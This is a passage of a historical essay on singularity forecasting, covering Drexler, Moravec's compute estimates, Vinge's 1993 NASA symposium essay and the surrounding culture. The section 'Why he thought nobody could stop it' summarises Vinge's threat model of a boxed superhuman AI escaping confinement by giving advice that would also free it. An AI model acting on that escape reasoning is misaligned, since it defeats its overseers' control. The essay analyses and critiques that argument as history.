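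In a chapter called "The Limits to Growth", Drexler accepted that limits exist but argued that physical law sets them very far beyond those in the World3 model. Another chapter added a means of manufacture to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. It argued that assemblers could build computers that think about a million times faster than a brain, and that such machines would speed up the design of everything else.

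In 1986 Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the public for nanotechnology, and in 1989 it held a conference on the subject at Stanford. Such membership groups outlived the projects that inspired them. Keith Henson of the L5 Society was still posting on the Extropians' mailing list in 2013, when he shared a review of a history of O'Neill and Drexler (Henson, 2013, *For your amusement*).

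### How a visioneer wins support

Patrick McCray tells that history in *The Visioneers*. He thought the word "futurist" was too broad for these men and called them "visioneers" instead. Technology Liberation Front (2013) explains that the term covers people who have an ambitious vision, do detailed scientific and engineering work towards it, and promote it to a wide public.

O'Neill used equations to answer the objection that his colonies were impossible, which allowed a respectable journal to publish his work. The NASA study's paintings of hillsides and rivers inside a wheel-shaped colony showed readers who could not follow the equations what living there might be like. The popular books recruited members, who wrote to Congress and kept a newsletter going when there was no grant.

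But calculating that a machine would break no law of physics does not show that anyone can build it or would pay for it. According to the publisher's description of *Visioneers* on Akademibokhandeln's site, both men struggled to fund their work and overcome their colleagues' doubts, and the LSD advocate Timothy Leary was among those who adopted and changed their ideas.

Jones likes the book but thinks it accepts too much of Drexler's account, in which the scientific establishment used his vision to win money for nanotechnology and then pushed him aside. The federal programmes came later, from 2000. Jones points out that science is competitive and worldwide, so if assemblers were within reach, some ambitious group would have built one and become famous, whatever senior Americans thought. He suspects that the visions were partly flawed and partly too early, and that society had become worse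 at large projects.

Jones blames the last of these partly on the visioneers' politics. He writes that they and their backers mostly wanted a small state, and that once governments had moved in that direction, nobody was left to pay for cities in space. This explanation fits the later enthusiasts better than O'Neill, who sought money from NASA and Congress. Taillandier (2021), in *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, finds several kinds of postwar liberalism in such futures, including faith in the market's ability to organize knowledge. Visions of abundance without central planning suited the politics of the Reagan years.

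### Vinge's 1983 column

Vernor Vinge came to the subject through a problem in writing fiction. He taught at San Diego State University and had published science fiction since 1965. In one of his first stories, a chimpanzee's brain is linked to a computer. The Unofficial Hugo Book Club Blog's *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024) quotes him as saying that simple extrapolation left him "precipitated over an abyss". If a chimpanzee could be improved to think like a person, a similarly improved person would think in ways Vinge could not describe. When he proposed a sequel about such a person, the editor John W. Campbell told him that no one, including Vinge, could write it.

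In January 1983 Vinge turned the problem into a forecast in a guest column for *Omni*, a glossy magazine of science and science fiction from the publishers of *Penthouse*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote that people would soon create minds greater than their own. Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died* quotes his comparison of what would follow to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Unlike Ulam's essential singularity, which came from mathematics, Vinge's image came from physics, and ordinary readers had at least heard of black holes.

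Vinge was more certain of the outcome than of how it would happen. Fisher and Severini note that he thought the technical process "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important". This made the column hard to refute, because a reader who doubted one route to superhuman minds could not be sure that Vinge was relying on it.

In the same column, Vinge wrote that the singularity already haunted science fiction writers because it made a realistic interstellar future impossible to extrapolate. Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* quotes his solution for a story set more than a century ahead: "one needs a nuclear war in between". The war would destroy the industry that might otherwise build superhuman machines, so the characters could still be people whom readers understand.

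Vinge was commenting on plots and didn't say how likely he thought a war was. But he could make the remark in passing because readers were familiar with the idea of a ruined future. Brians (2016), in *Nuclear Holocausts*, found that stories set long after an atomic war considerably outnumber those about the war itself. In 1982 Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* had described human extinction to readers of the *New Yorker*, and about a million people had marched in New York against nuclear weapons. In 1955 von Neumann had seen weapons as the crisis towards which technology was accelerating, whereas Vinge saw war as an event that might stop the acceleration.

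His column in *Omni* carried weight because other prominent figures wrote the same column. O'Neill had written it in July 1980, according to Author Wars' *First Word (Omni, July 1980)*. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, wrote it in April 1983, and George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, wrote it in June 1984.

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, calls the column the true origin of today's warnings that AI could cause human extinction. That seems too strong. The passages people quote from the column describe a world that humans cannot understand, but not necessarily one without humans, and Klainerman himself says that Vinge adopted Good's argument.

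### Marooned in Realtime and other fiction

Vinge dealt with the difficulty in his novels by not showing the singularity directly. In *The Peace War* (1984), a group that controls an impenetrable force field has suppressed advanced technology for half a century. *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) is a murder mystery among a few hundred people who have travelled into the far future inside such fields. Everyone else has disappeared. Stewart Brand's *The Singularity* (1999) describes how the survivors piece together the last years of civilisation, when innovations that had once taken years came in months and then in days, until the record stops.

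The characters never establish what happened, so Vinge did not have to describe a superhuman mind. In an afterword, he wrote that a real singularity was unlikely to make humanity vanish so cleanly. Brand reports that he still predicted one would occur within his readers' lifetimes.

Other writers explored similar ideas. In *Golem XIV* (1981), the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem wrote about an American military computer that becomes so intelligent that it loses interest in strategy. In Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, which Vinge later cited, engineered cells rather than computers transform humanity, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction.

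Minsky, a leading AI scientist, linked the novelists to the laboratories. His foreword to *Engines of Creation* and his afterword to *True Names*, Vinge's 1981 story about hackers in a shared virtual world, showed readers that he took both authors seriously. The Engines of Our Ingenuity recounts that in the afterword he expected machines to take over intellectual work, including programming, and warned of the danger of entrusting them with our wishes.

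### Science fiction writers and missile defence

A few science fiction writers reached the government more directly. In late 1980, soon after Reagan's election, the novelist Jerry Pournelle gathered writers, engineers, retired officers and space enthusiasts at the novelist Larry Niven's home near Los Angeles. They called themselves the Citizens' Advisory Council on National Space Policy. Robert Heinlein and Greg Bear took part. Pournelle was also active in the L5 Society.

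The council sent papers to Reagan's staff urging a larger space programme and missile defence. On 23 March 1983 Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and the Strategic Defense Initiative followed. Pournelle later claimed that some of the speech drew on the council's work. Reagan wrote a letter praising the council, but he had been interested in missile defence since at least 1979, and the physicist Edward Teller was also lobbying him. The writers probably contributed more by winning supporters for missile defence and supplying vocabulary than by giving Reagan the idea.

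Science fiction writers disagreed about the programme. Arthur C. Clarke, who co-wrote *2001*, opposed it and quarrelled over it with Heinlein in Niven's living room. The council promoted space stations and defences, not superhuman machines. Later forecasters of a singularity inherited from it a set of acquaintances and the expectation that officials would listen to novelists.

### Hans Moravec reads a date from the retina

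In 1979, at Stanford, one of Hans Moravec's robots crossed a room full of chairs without hitting any. It took about five hours because the robot stopped to compute after every metre. The experience may well have convinced Moravec that robots mostly needed faster computers.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec calculated how much faster. He started with the retina, because researchers understood its work well enough to compare it with a computer program:

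1. The retina processes an image of about a million points roughly ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 calculations to do a similar job at each point, so the retina's work amounts to a billion calculations a second.
3. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but about 100,000 times its volume. Moravec took 10,000 as a compromise.
4. A computer doing the whole brain's work would therefore need about 10 trillion calculations a second.

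He put this at about 1,000 times the speed of the best supercomputers of 1988. He estimated that computing power per dollar had grown a thousandfold every twenty years since 1900, so closing the gap would take about twenty years. He concluded that a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030.

The third step looks like the weakest, but it barely affects the date. The dates below come from applying his trend to the supercomputers of 1988.

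| Brain compared with retina | Calculations per second | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times (by neurons) | 1 trillion | 2001 |
| 10,000 times (his compromise) | 10 trillion | 2008 |
| 100,000 times (by volume) | 100 trillion | 2015 |

A hundredfold difference in estimates of the brain's computing power moves the date by only about 13 years. This makes the forecast seem more reliable than it is, because every date in the table also assumes that enough computing power will produce intelligence, or at least that the software will not take long. The hardware predictions were fairly accurate. Japan's Earth Simulator passed 10 trillion calculations a second in 2002, though it cost far more than $10 million. By 2017 a graphics card costing about $700 could do the same, but neither machine had humanlike intelligence.

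Moravec went on to predict that people would copy their minds into machines and that our artificial descendants would take over from us. He seemed content with this, as the title suggests. His sponsors had more modest interests and paid for machines that could find their way around a room. The US Office of Naval Research had been the main supporter of his laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University since 1981, with some help from a company that made security robots. The forecast was a by-product of this research, and publication by Harvard University Press gave it prestige.

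### The Fifth Generation, Strategic Computing and the slump

Governments were spending much more on nearer goals. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would use many processors at once to reason from stored knowledge. The planners hoped these machines would converse and translate. The government spent about $400 million on the project.

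American computer scientists used the Japanese plan to argue for money of their own. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced Strategic Computing, a programme based partly on a belief about what Japan might achieve. DARPA planned to spend $600 million over five years and ended up spending about $1 billion over a decade. It promised the army a self-driving vehicle, pilots an electronic assistant and the navy a system to help manage battles. Carnegie Mellon's robotics researchers received some of the money.

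The results disappointed their funders. DARPA's vehicle learned to follow a road in good conditions, but shadows could confuse it. Japan built working parallel machines, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers wanted specialized ones. The American market for computers designed to run AI programs collapsed in 1987. That year Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office and cut AI spending sharply. He regarded expert systems, the programs that applied rules gathered from human specialists, as little more than clever programming.

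*Mind Children* came out the following year. Smart (2001), in *What is the Singularity?*, praises Minsky, Drexler and Moravec for risking their professional reputations on popular books between 1985 and 1988. Judging by the dates, the boldest forecasts were probably not a response to the slump. Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, traces singularity thinking to an essay Moravec wrote in 1978. Drexler's paper appeared in 1981, and Vinge published his column while AI funding was rising. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name, published an early version of the idea of ever shorter doublings that Ord discusses.

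Still, the slump did these forecasts less harm than one might expect. A company that had promised a useful expert system by 1987 looked foolish when the system failed. Moravec could explain his own robots' stupidity by pointing out that their computers had about a millionth of the brain's power. This was a fair point, but it meant that no failure of 1980s AI could count against the date he had forecast. Minsky doubted the commercial promises but still supported more distant forecasts. In 1984 he and the AI researcher Roger Schank warned their colleagues that business enthusiasm for AI was out of hand and would end in disappointment. Two years later he was recommending Drexler's assemblers to the public.

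## Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay and the NASA symposium that hosted it

### Vision-21

Ten years after his column in *Omni*, Vernor Vinge presented his forecast to aerospace engineers in a paper titled *The Coming Technological Singularity*. The occasion was a symposium held in Westlake, Ohio, near Cleveland, on 30 and 31 March 1993. Members of Vision-21, a volunteer group at NASA's Lewis Research Center, hosted it. Lewis, which specialized in engines and power systems, sponsored the meeting with the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In December NASA published the papers, notes from the workshops and a transcript of the panel discussion as *Vision-21* (1993).

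The symposium met in a Holiday Inn, although the catalogue entry for NASA's *Vision 21* (1993) gives the venue as the research centre itself. The entry gives the purpose as encouraging the science needed to explore and develop space "over the next thousand years". Vinge's paper was an odd fit for that purpose because he expected the human era to end in about thirty years.

Marc Millis, a Lewis engineer, used an S-curve adapted from a business book to explain why the group existed. Engineers work on a new technology for some time with little result, then find a useful version and improve it quickly, until physical limits shrink the gains from further effort. To go beyond those limits, they need a different technology, with its own S-curve. Millis wrote that nobody invented the steamship by mastering sails, or the transistor by mastering vacuum tubes. But by the time an organization needs an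 alternative, everyone in it is an expert in the old technology. A space propulsion workshop that Millis led concluded that rocketry was nearing the flat top of its curve.

Vision-21 tried to protect new ideas from early criticism. At its smaller meetings, listeners used a worksheet to list what was positive about an idea, then what was interesting, and only then what was negative. Millis also drew an idea's development as a staircase, with "a wishful vision" at the bottom and science, technology and commerce above it. He admitted that nobody could yet trace a breakthrough to the group's work.

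Geoffrey Landis, who worked at Lewis for a contractor and also wrote science fiction, complained of growing pressure to think short-term. He wrote that researchers had orders to get something on the market within three years or face cancellation. He called visionaries "an endangered species" and, while he agreed that products were important, thought somebody also had to look further ahead.

The organizers therefore invited four main speakers who had each contributed to two fields. Hans Moravec had worked on robots and on tethers for moving things into orbit. Carol Stoker, of NASA's Ames Research Center, studied Mars and remotely controlled robots. Myron Krueger had pioneered virtual reality as both a technology and an art. Vinge was a mathematician and computer scientist who also wrote novels, so they invited him partly for his fiction.

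Other participants brought posters. One described a program for simulating rocket engines, and another proposed an organization to survey and colonize the Milky Way. J. Storrs Hall of Rutgers University presented "utility fog", a cloud of tiny robots that would link together to imitate ordinary objects.

The printed list of attendees has 75 names, including 35 people who worked at Lewis and 15 who worked at other NASA centres or for contractors. The rest included academics, a scientist from Los Alamos, someone from a virtual reality journal and a few science fiction writers. The list begins at the letter D and omits the general chairman, Sheila Bailey, so perhaps fifteen or twenty more people attended. Most of the people at this small meeting built or tested aerospace hardware for a living.

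### Four routes and a window of dates

Vinge began *The Coming Technological Singularity* with a forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He described four ways in which this intelligence might appear:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman mind.
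- People become so closely linked to computers that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, but extra routes add less if they are likely to fail together. If each of the four routes had a 30% chance of success and they were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 76%. If the first three succeeded or failed together, it would be 51%. The forecast relied heavily on one trend, the improvement of computer hardware. Vinge himself wrote that the first three routes depended largely on it, and according to a note in a 2013 reprint in *The Transhumanist Reader*, the fourth does too, indirectly.

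That trend was the growth of computing power, which Vinge called "amazingly steady", citing Moravec's *Mind Children*. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that for thirty years AI enthusiasts had been promising such machines within the next thirty. Vinge responded by giving calendar dates, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. As of December 2026, that window has four years left. Its end is seven years later than the essay's opening sentence implies, because thirty years from 1993 is 2023.

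Vinge explained why the change would be sudden by comparing it with evolution. Animals mostly adapt to problems no faster than natural selection allows, which takes many generations. People can imagine an action and reject it without trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected a superhuman mind to run such simulations much faster still, and to use them to create its own successors. He thought developments that people had placed a million years away would probably happen in the next century.

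This comparison makes faster progress plausible, but it leaves out that a mind can test a plan in its head only if it knows enough about the world for the test to be accurate. Evolution didn't need such knowledge, because it worked through real animals living in real conditions. A very fast thinker who wanted to know how a new drug affects people over ten years might still have to wait for some of those years.

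Vinge cited Ulam's account of von Neumann as an earlier use of the word "singularity", and quoted Good on machines that design better machines. He thought Good had understood the runaway process but had not followed it to its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits.

### Why he thought nobody could stop it

Vinge claimed that if the singularity is possible, it will happen. He wrote that work would continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. Each advance in automation gives whoever has it an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids such an advance merely ensures that someone else gets it first.

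Vinge offered no historical cases, and countries do sometimes give up useful weapons. In January 1993, two months before the symposium, 130 countries signed a treaty banning chemical weapons. But his argument is stronger for computers than for most weapons, because almost every improvement in computing also helps somebody make money, while nerve gas has few peaceful uses. The argument is also about people's motives, so it can't show that superhuman machines are possible or when they might arrive.

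Drexler had suggested that people could use such machines safely by confining them or by building rules into them. Vinge rejected both methods. Against confinement, he asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, ten years for the prisoner last about five minutes for the masters. Over several years, he argued, the prisoner would surely think of helpful advice that would also free the prisoner if the masters followed it.

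The prisoner's speed is also a handicap. If the masters take one minute to reply to a question, the prisoner waits almost two years. In that time the prisoner can plan at great length but learn very little about the masters, who reveal even less if they ask only narrow questions. Vinge showed that confinement would be risky, but he made the stronger claim that it was "intrinsically impractical".

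Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, so competitors would prefer the more dangerous version. This objection depends on his earlier claim about competition. If companies or governments could agree on the same rules and check that everyone followed them, safe machines would not have to compete with unsafe ones.

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. The prisoner in the house is an example of "weak superhumanity", an ordinary mind that runs very fast. "Strong superhumanity" would be a different kind of mind. He asked whether a dog's mind, sped up to live a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight, and he evidently thought it would not. He believed that most writers on the subject had imagined only the weak kind.

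Vinge thought the results of a singularity could be "pretty bad". Human extinction was one possibility, but he suggested that another might be more frightening. Superhuman minds might find many different uses for minds of roughly human ability, as people do for animals. Some of these humanlike minds might only process signals. Others might resemble people, except that they would be so devoted to their task that a person who behaved the same way would be put in a mental hospital.

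### The case for amplifying people

Vinge called the singularity unstoppable but argued that people could still influence how it began, just as a small push can determine where an avalanche starts. He devoted much of the essay to one way of doing this, which he called intelligence amplification. Researchers would use computers to make people more capable instead of trying to build a separate mind.

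Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence would probably be much easier than creating pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human brain. He proposed chess tournaments for teams that paired a person with a computer, software to help groups work together, and ways to use a network without sitting at a desk. He also suggested electronic links to the nervous system. A link carrying only 100 bits a second could help some stroke patients communicate, while a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million. In his boldest proposal, researchers would give animal embryos access to simulated neural circuits while their brains were still forming.

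Vinge expected the fastest progress from the internet, which few members of the public had used in 1993. He wrote that it might "run us into the Singularity before anything else".

Several of the modest proposals came about. The world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a match with computer assistance in 1998, and billions of people now carry a networked computer in their pocket. But it is hard to say when this route has succeeded. Vinge wrote in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. By that standard, superhuman intelligence had arrived before the earliest date in his forecast, though he plainly didn't think so.

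Vinge had hoped that amplifying people would prove safer than AI, but he admitted he could not show this. An early reader had warned him that amplifying people might create "a rather sinister elite". He suggested that a mind built from scratch might be kinder, because people have inherited a habit of deadly competition from millions of years of evolution. Even the best outcome troubled him, because someone who lived for thousands of years would have to keep growing to avoid repeating the same thoughts, and might end with little sympathy for the person they had been. If minds could also be copied and merged, he thought the new era would be too different for people to judge as good or evil.

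### The hardware gap in years

Unlike many forecasters, Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. He began with a workshop that the supercomputer company Thinking Machines held in August 1992, where specialists disagreed about how much computing a brain does. A minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than most people believed, which could make the gap as large as a factor of ten billion.

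As with Moravec's estimates of the brain, steady doubling brings the dates much closer together than the figures suggest. If a computer falls short of the brain by a factor $G$, and computing power doubles every $d$ years, it catches up after

$$T = d \log_2 G$$

years. A factor of a thousand takes about 10 doublings and a factor of ten billion about 33. The table starts from the machines of 1992 and uses two doubling times. The slower one is close to the thousandfold growth every twenty years that Moravec had assumed.

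| Gap in 1992 | Doublings | Date if power doubles every 18 months | Date if power doubles every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 10 | 2007 | 2012 |
| 10 billion times | 33 | 2042 | 2058 |

Most people at the workshop agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. With a doubling time of 18 months, this implies that the brain was about a hundred to a hundred million times more powerful than computers at the time. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 starts three years later and ends two years earlier. The larger of the two minority estimates falls outside both ranges.

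This overlap is somewhat surprising, because Vinge did not think powerful hardware would be enough. He expected the software to need many false starts, so that a machine would become self-aware only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. His latest date left little room for this delay. If hardware caught up in 2032 and the software took ten more years, his forecast would fail even though the experts had been right about the hardware.

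If the larger gap is correct, the table merely moves hardware parity to 2042, but Vinge wrote that the singularity might never happen. He did not expect the doubling to continue by itself. As chips became more complicated, engineers would need machines to do more of the design work. If machines never became clever enough to help, progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s. People would have some very powerful computers, but, in Vinge's account, nothing would wake up. He compared this to the golden age without progress that Stent had predicted. He allowed that the same thing might happen if the philosopher John Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose, who both argued against machine minds, was right.

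Computing power did not level off on schedule. The clock speed of ordinary processors stopped rising quickly around 2005, but engineers put more processors on each chip and total computing power kept growing. This removed one reason to doubt the forecast but did little to confirm it, because someone who expected no singularity might also have predicted faster chips. Vinge returned to the subject in a 2007 talk called *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* Brand reports in *Non-Singularity scenarios* that Vinge still considered a singularity in the next few decades the most likely outcome.

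### What the symposium made of it

Vinge led an informal session on the first day. An engineer named Tim Sarver-Verhey took notes, which fill less than a page and contain nothing about the end of the human era. Rob Fisher, a sculptor from Carnegie Mellon University, talked with Vinge about how artists use powerful computers, which he saw as an example of people and machines working together. The group then discussed the internet. Some worried that universities, government and industry would pull ahead of everyone else. Vinge and another participant replied that public access was growing, for example through Cleveland's free local network.

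The idea received more attention the next day, in a session led by Moravec. His paper, *Pigs in Cyberspace*, went further than Vinge's, describing intelligent machines that spread through space and turn ever more of its matter into computers. People who copied their minds into this network would have to give up their simulated bodies, and then most of their human ways of thinking, to keep up with the other programs. Moravec added that we are "almost certainly" living in such a simulation already.

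Millis took the notes at Moravec's session and connected the subject with what Vinge had called a technological singularity. His date for machines more intelligent than their creators was 2030 to 2050, a range that begins in the year Vinge's ends. The engineers disputed Moravec's assumptions and doubted that a practically immortal mind would keep an instinct for survival of the fittest. Some thought a huge collective mind might become a bureaucracy, with its parts too busy communicating to get anything done. Others wondered whether such minds would find a way to make themselves happy and then lose interest in everything else.

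These objections were reasonable, and later writers on AI have discussed similar ones at length. But the arguments were mostly about what superhuman machines would want. NASA printed no comparable discussion of whether Vinge's hardware trend justified his dates.

Landis chose questions for the closing panel from those the audience had written down. The speakers first discussed whether virtual reality could ever pass for the real thing. Landis later asked what purpose machines would have once they were smarter than people. Moravec answered that they would compete against each other, and Vinge pointed out that Moravec had not said they would compete against us. "No, we are out of the game," Moravec replied. He imagined companies becoming automated from the factory floor to the president's office and paying taxes that would support everyone else in retirement.

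Krueger was unconvinced, suspecting that computers would cooperate, or even stagnate, unless somebody programmed them to compete. Vinge answered that the first successful robots would probably come from makers who had a reason to build in competitiveness. His answer relied on the same pressure that he thought would defeat any ban.

Another question was how anyone could design something more intelligent than themselves. Vinge said it was impossible if designing a thing meant understanding it as well as a carpenter understands a cabinet. But programmers could set up tools to produce many partial solutions, keep whatever worked and repeat the process, without understanding the result. He compared this with having children. Moravec added that in robotics, programs that learned their own settings already worked much better than those people had written by hand. Companies now develop AI systems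 in much this way, and Vinge's description may be the most accurate forecast anyone made at the symposium.

The panel then turned to how new technology gets from the laboratory into use. Krueger thought American research agencies were slow and followed fashion, and said the National Science Foundation had been the last to take an interest in virtual reality. He wanted the agencies to give junior researchers small sums without requiring proposals. When Moravec asked who was winning, Krueger said the Japanese were currently winning economically, because they had turned ideas into action.

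Landis had asked how to get from where we are to where we want to be. If people were going to build machines within fifty years that would put them out of business, Stoker asked, "is that where we want to be?" Krueger said he did not expect a shortage of things to do. He added that there was a race to reach "this place you don't want to go", but Stoker interrupted as he began to say what would happen to anyone who didn't get there first.

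She told him that they were heading for a collision. He replied that people had already accepted, without much distress, that oxen were stronger than they were and calculators better at arithmetic. Moravec thought robots might let people live as hunter-gatherers had, in small groups with plenty of free time. Stoker asked what people would do with infinite free time if machines were better at everything. Moravec said that the machines would become part of the landscape, and Landis moved on to the final question.

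Vinge took no part in this exchange, although Stoker had raised the main issue of his paper. For the final question, each panellist named a technology they would like to have immediately. Vinge asked for a cheap way to lift cargo into orbit, and apologized that it did not fit with everything else they had said.

### *Whole Earth Review* and free copies

The essay soon reached readers with little interest in spaceflight. Stewart Brand, who had supported O'Neill's space colonies in the 1970s, guest-edited the Summer 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine that had grown out of his catalogue. He asked Vinge for an article on the singularity. Vinge replied that he had just presented a paper on it in Ohio, and he revised that paper for the magazine.

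Vinge's essay appeared in the winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*. The lead articles were about the sexual abuse of children, and others covered French farming, alternatives to school and corporate reform. In his introduction, Brand wrote that the idea had haunted him since he read *Marooned in Realtime*, and that accelerating technology was already distorting institutions. He also mentioned the NASA symposium and the Hugo Award, science fiction's best-known prize, which Vinge had won that year.

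Brand also remarked that he could think of no other technical paper with so many references to science fiction. Nine of the 30 entries in NASA's printed source list are novels or stories. The magazine version omits the passages that cited Frank Herbert's *Dune* and stories by Larry Niven and Michael Swanwick.

The magazine version also sounds more certain. In Ohio, Vinge had written "I argue in this paper that we are on the edge" of a change as great as the rise of human life. For the magazine he cut the first six words and stated the claim as fact. He also cut his admission that new ideas might only seem to be spreading faster because he was getting old and losing his imagination. These are ordinary cuts for a magazine, but they removed some of the signs that he was speculating.

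The magazine's editors printed a reply by the neurobiologist William Calvin, *Cautions on the Superhuman Transition*, directly after Vinge's essay. The essay usually circulated online without this reply.

On his university web page, Vinge allowed anyone to copy, translate or distribute the full text in any medium, as long as they kept his notice. Just below the notice, he named the NASA symposium and gave the number of the published proceedings, so any complete copy also included NASA's name. Moravec put the magazine version on his own university pages and kept the credit to the symposium. *Singularita*, Jan Kučera's 1998 Czech translation of Vinge (1993), also kept it. The essay later appeared on a site devoted to Ray Kurzweil's writings.

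By 1998 the idea had drawn enough interest for the economist Robin Hanson to invite 34 people to debate it online in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He complained that earlier conversations had ranged too widely to test it. Vinge replied with a much milder claim than he had made in Ohio. He called superhuman intelligence "a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continued for a few more years, and said that it would make later progress harder to understand. He added that nothing in his version had to become infinite, and that his scenarios were not consistent with one another.

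### What NASA's name added

Vinge presented the essay at a symposium sponsored by NASA, which gave it a report number and a permanent place in a public archive, where it is filed under astronautics. Almost every later copy credited NASA as the sponsor, so even someone who found the text online in 1998 and had never heard of Vinge could see its connection to the agency that landed people on the Moon. That probably made some readers take a startling claim more seriously than if it had come from a novelist's home page.

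NASA did not endorse the forecast, and there is no sign that anyone there checked it. The organizers had asked for "speculative far-term concepts", which Millis placed at the bottom of his staircase, below science. In one entry in his list of sources, which begins "Help!", Vinge asks readers where Good had published a particular idea, and a referee would probably not have accepted that. The volunteers who invited him wanted their colleagues to think more freely, but those colleagues mostly went back to discussing networks, Mars rovers and engines.

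NASA's name can't explain most of the essay's success either. Moravec's paper had the same sponsor, appeared in the same volume and made even bolder claims, yet far fewer people quote it. Vinge had a memorable word, a range of dates and a text that anyone could copy. He also had the support of Brand, who already believed in the idea because of a novel. In MIT Technology Review's *Vinge's Singular Vision* (2006), Brand attributed Vinge's influence on technologists to his fiction and did not mention NASA.

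## The political and cultural climate of the early 1990s

Vinge gave his paper in Ohio fifteen months after the Soviet Union dissolved, in the same spring that *Wired*, a magazine about the digital revolution, published its first issue. Americans had good reasons for gloom when he wrote the paper, although people often remember the early 1990s as hopeful. Most of the period's optimists were excited about computer networks rather than superhuman machines, so their optimism may not have helped his forecast much.

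### Fukuyama and the end of the Cold War

Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist who had worked at RAND, published his best-known article, *The End of History*, in the summer of 1989, a few months before the Berlin Wall fell. Fukuyama (1989) suggested that the world might have reached "the end point of mankind's ideological evolution", with Western liberal democracy as the final form of government. He meant that liberal democracy no longer had a serious rival as an idea about how to run a modern country, not that events would stop.

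Communist governments across eastern Europe collapsed that autumn, which made Fukuyama's article look prophetic, though a few months of events could hardly confirm a claim about all later history. Critics quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Does Democratic Wave Signal History's End?* pointed out that communism might revive, new ideologies might appear, or eastern Europe might turn to authoritarian rule. Fukuyama conceded that history might resume. Time's *The Beginning of Nonsense* more harshly described the giddiness of such articles as close to "nuttiness".

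Fukuyama expected the end of history to be "a very sad time" in which daring and imagination gave way to economic calculation and "the endless solving of technical problems". Gunther Stent had similarly argued in 1969 that prosperity would remove the desire to strive.

Fukuyama's argument could have helped singularity forecasts only indirectly. A reader convinced that the great political questions were settled might see technology as the main thing left that could transform the world, and so be more open to Vinge's forecast. But the two forecasts conflict, because Fukuyama expected people to run short of great things to do, while Vinge expected them to lose control of events. In 1999 Fukuyama himself wrote that history could not end while science continued, because biotechnology might change the human nature on which his argument rested. The early 1990s kept their appeal as a political ideal,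 and in 2024 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described a lasting victory for democracy as an "eternal 1991".

### The internet opens and *Wired* begins

The historian Roy Rosenzweig writes in *Wizards, Bureaucrats, Warriors & Hackers* that the *New York Times* had mentioned the internet only once before 1988, in an aside. The National Science Foundation, which paid for the main American network, barred most commercial traffic from it. The foundation relaxed this rule in stages and closed its network in April 1995, leaving the traffic to private companies. The World Wide Web made the internet much easier to use. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gave the Web's software away in April 1993, and programmers at the University of Illinois released Mosaic, the first popular browser, the same year.

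People also began to talk about networks differently. In *The Moment of Wired*, Thomas Streeter gives much of the credit to John Perry Barlow, a Grateful Dead lyricist who took the word "cyberspace" from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* and introduced it to general readers. They could then imagine the internet as an unexplored place instead of a set of tools with foreseeable uses. This probably helped Vinge, whose story *True Names* had described such a place three years before *Neuromancer*.

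Louis Rossetto and Jane Metcalfe founded *Wired* in San Francisco. Rossetto thought the only parallel to the coming social changes was "probably the discovery of fire". Nicholas Negroponte of MIT, who had invested in the magazine and wrote a column for it, expected the internet to "flatten organizations, globalize society, decentralize control". *Wired* had critics from the start. The Tow Center's *Optimism or Boosterism?* quotes a 1994 attack in *The Baffler*, a small magazine of cultural criticism, that called *Wired* an "aggressive apologist" for a new kind of capitalism. Fortune (2026) has since defended the era's internet culture as, at its best, a "big tent of hopeful ideas" that today's gloomier discussion of AI needs.

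Kevin Kelly, the magazine's executive editor, had earlier edited *Whole Earth Review*. In his book *Out of Control* (1994), he argued that the most complex systems, such as beehives and economies, work without anyone in charge, and that engineers who want machines of similar complexity will have to give up some control over them. He gave the example of an experiment that Loren Carpenter, a computer graphics expert, ran at a conference in Las Vegas. Several thousand people each held up a wand that was red on one side and green on the other. A computer counted the colours in each half of the hall and used them to move that half's paddle in a game of Pong, which the crowd played well without a leader.

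Vinge, like Kelly, wrote about people losing control to machines, but Kelly regarded this mostly as a way to get better results. In June 1995 *Wired* printed Kelly's interview with Vinge, "Singular Visionary" (Kelly 1995), with a headline about machines that would soon rule people as people had ruled animals. Vinge described his own view as "very narrow" and restated the argument of his Ohio paper in a few sentences.

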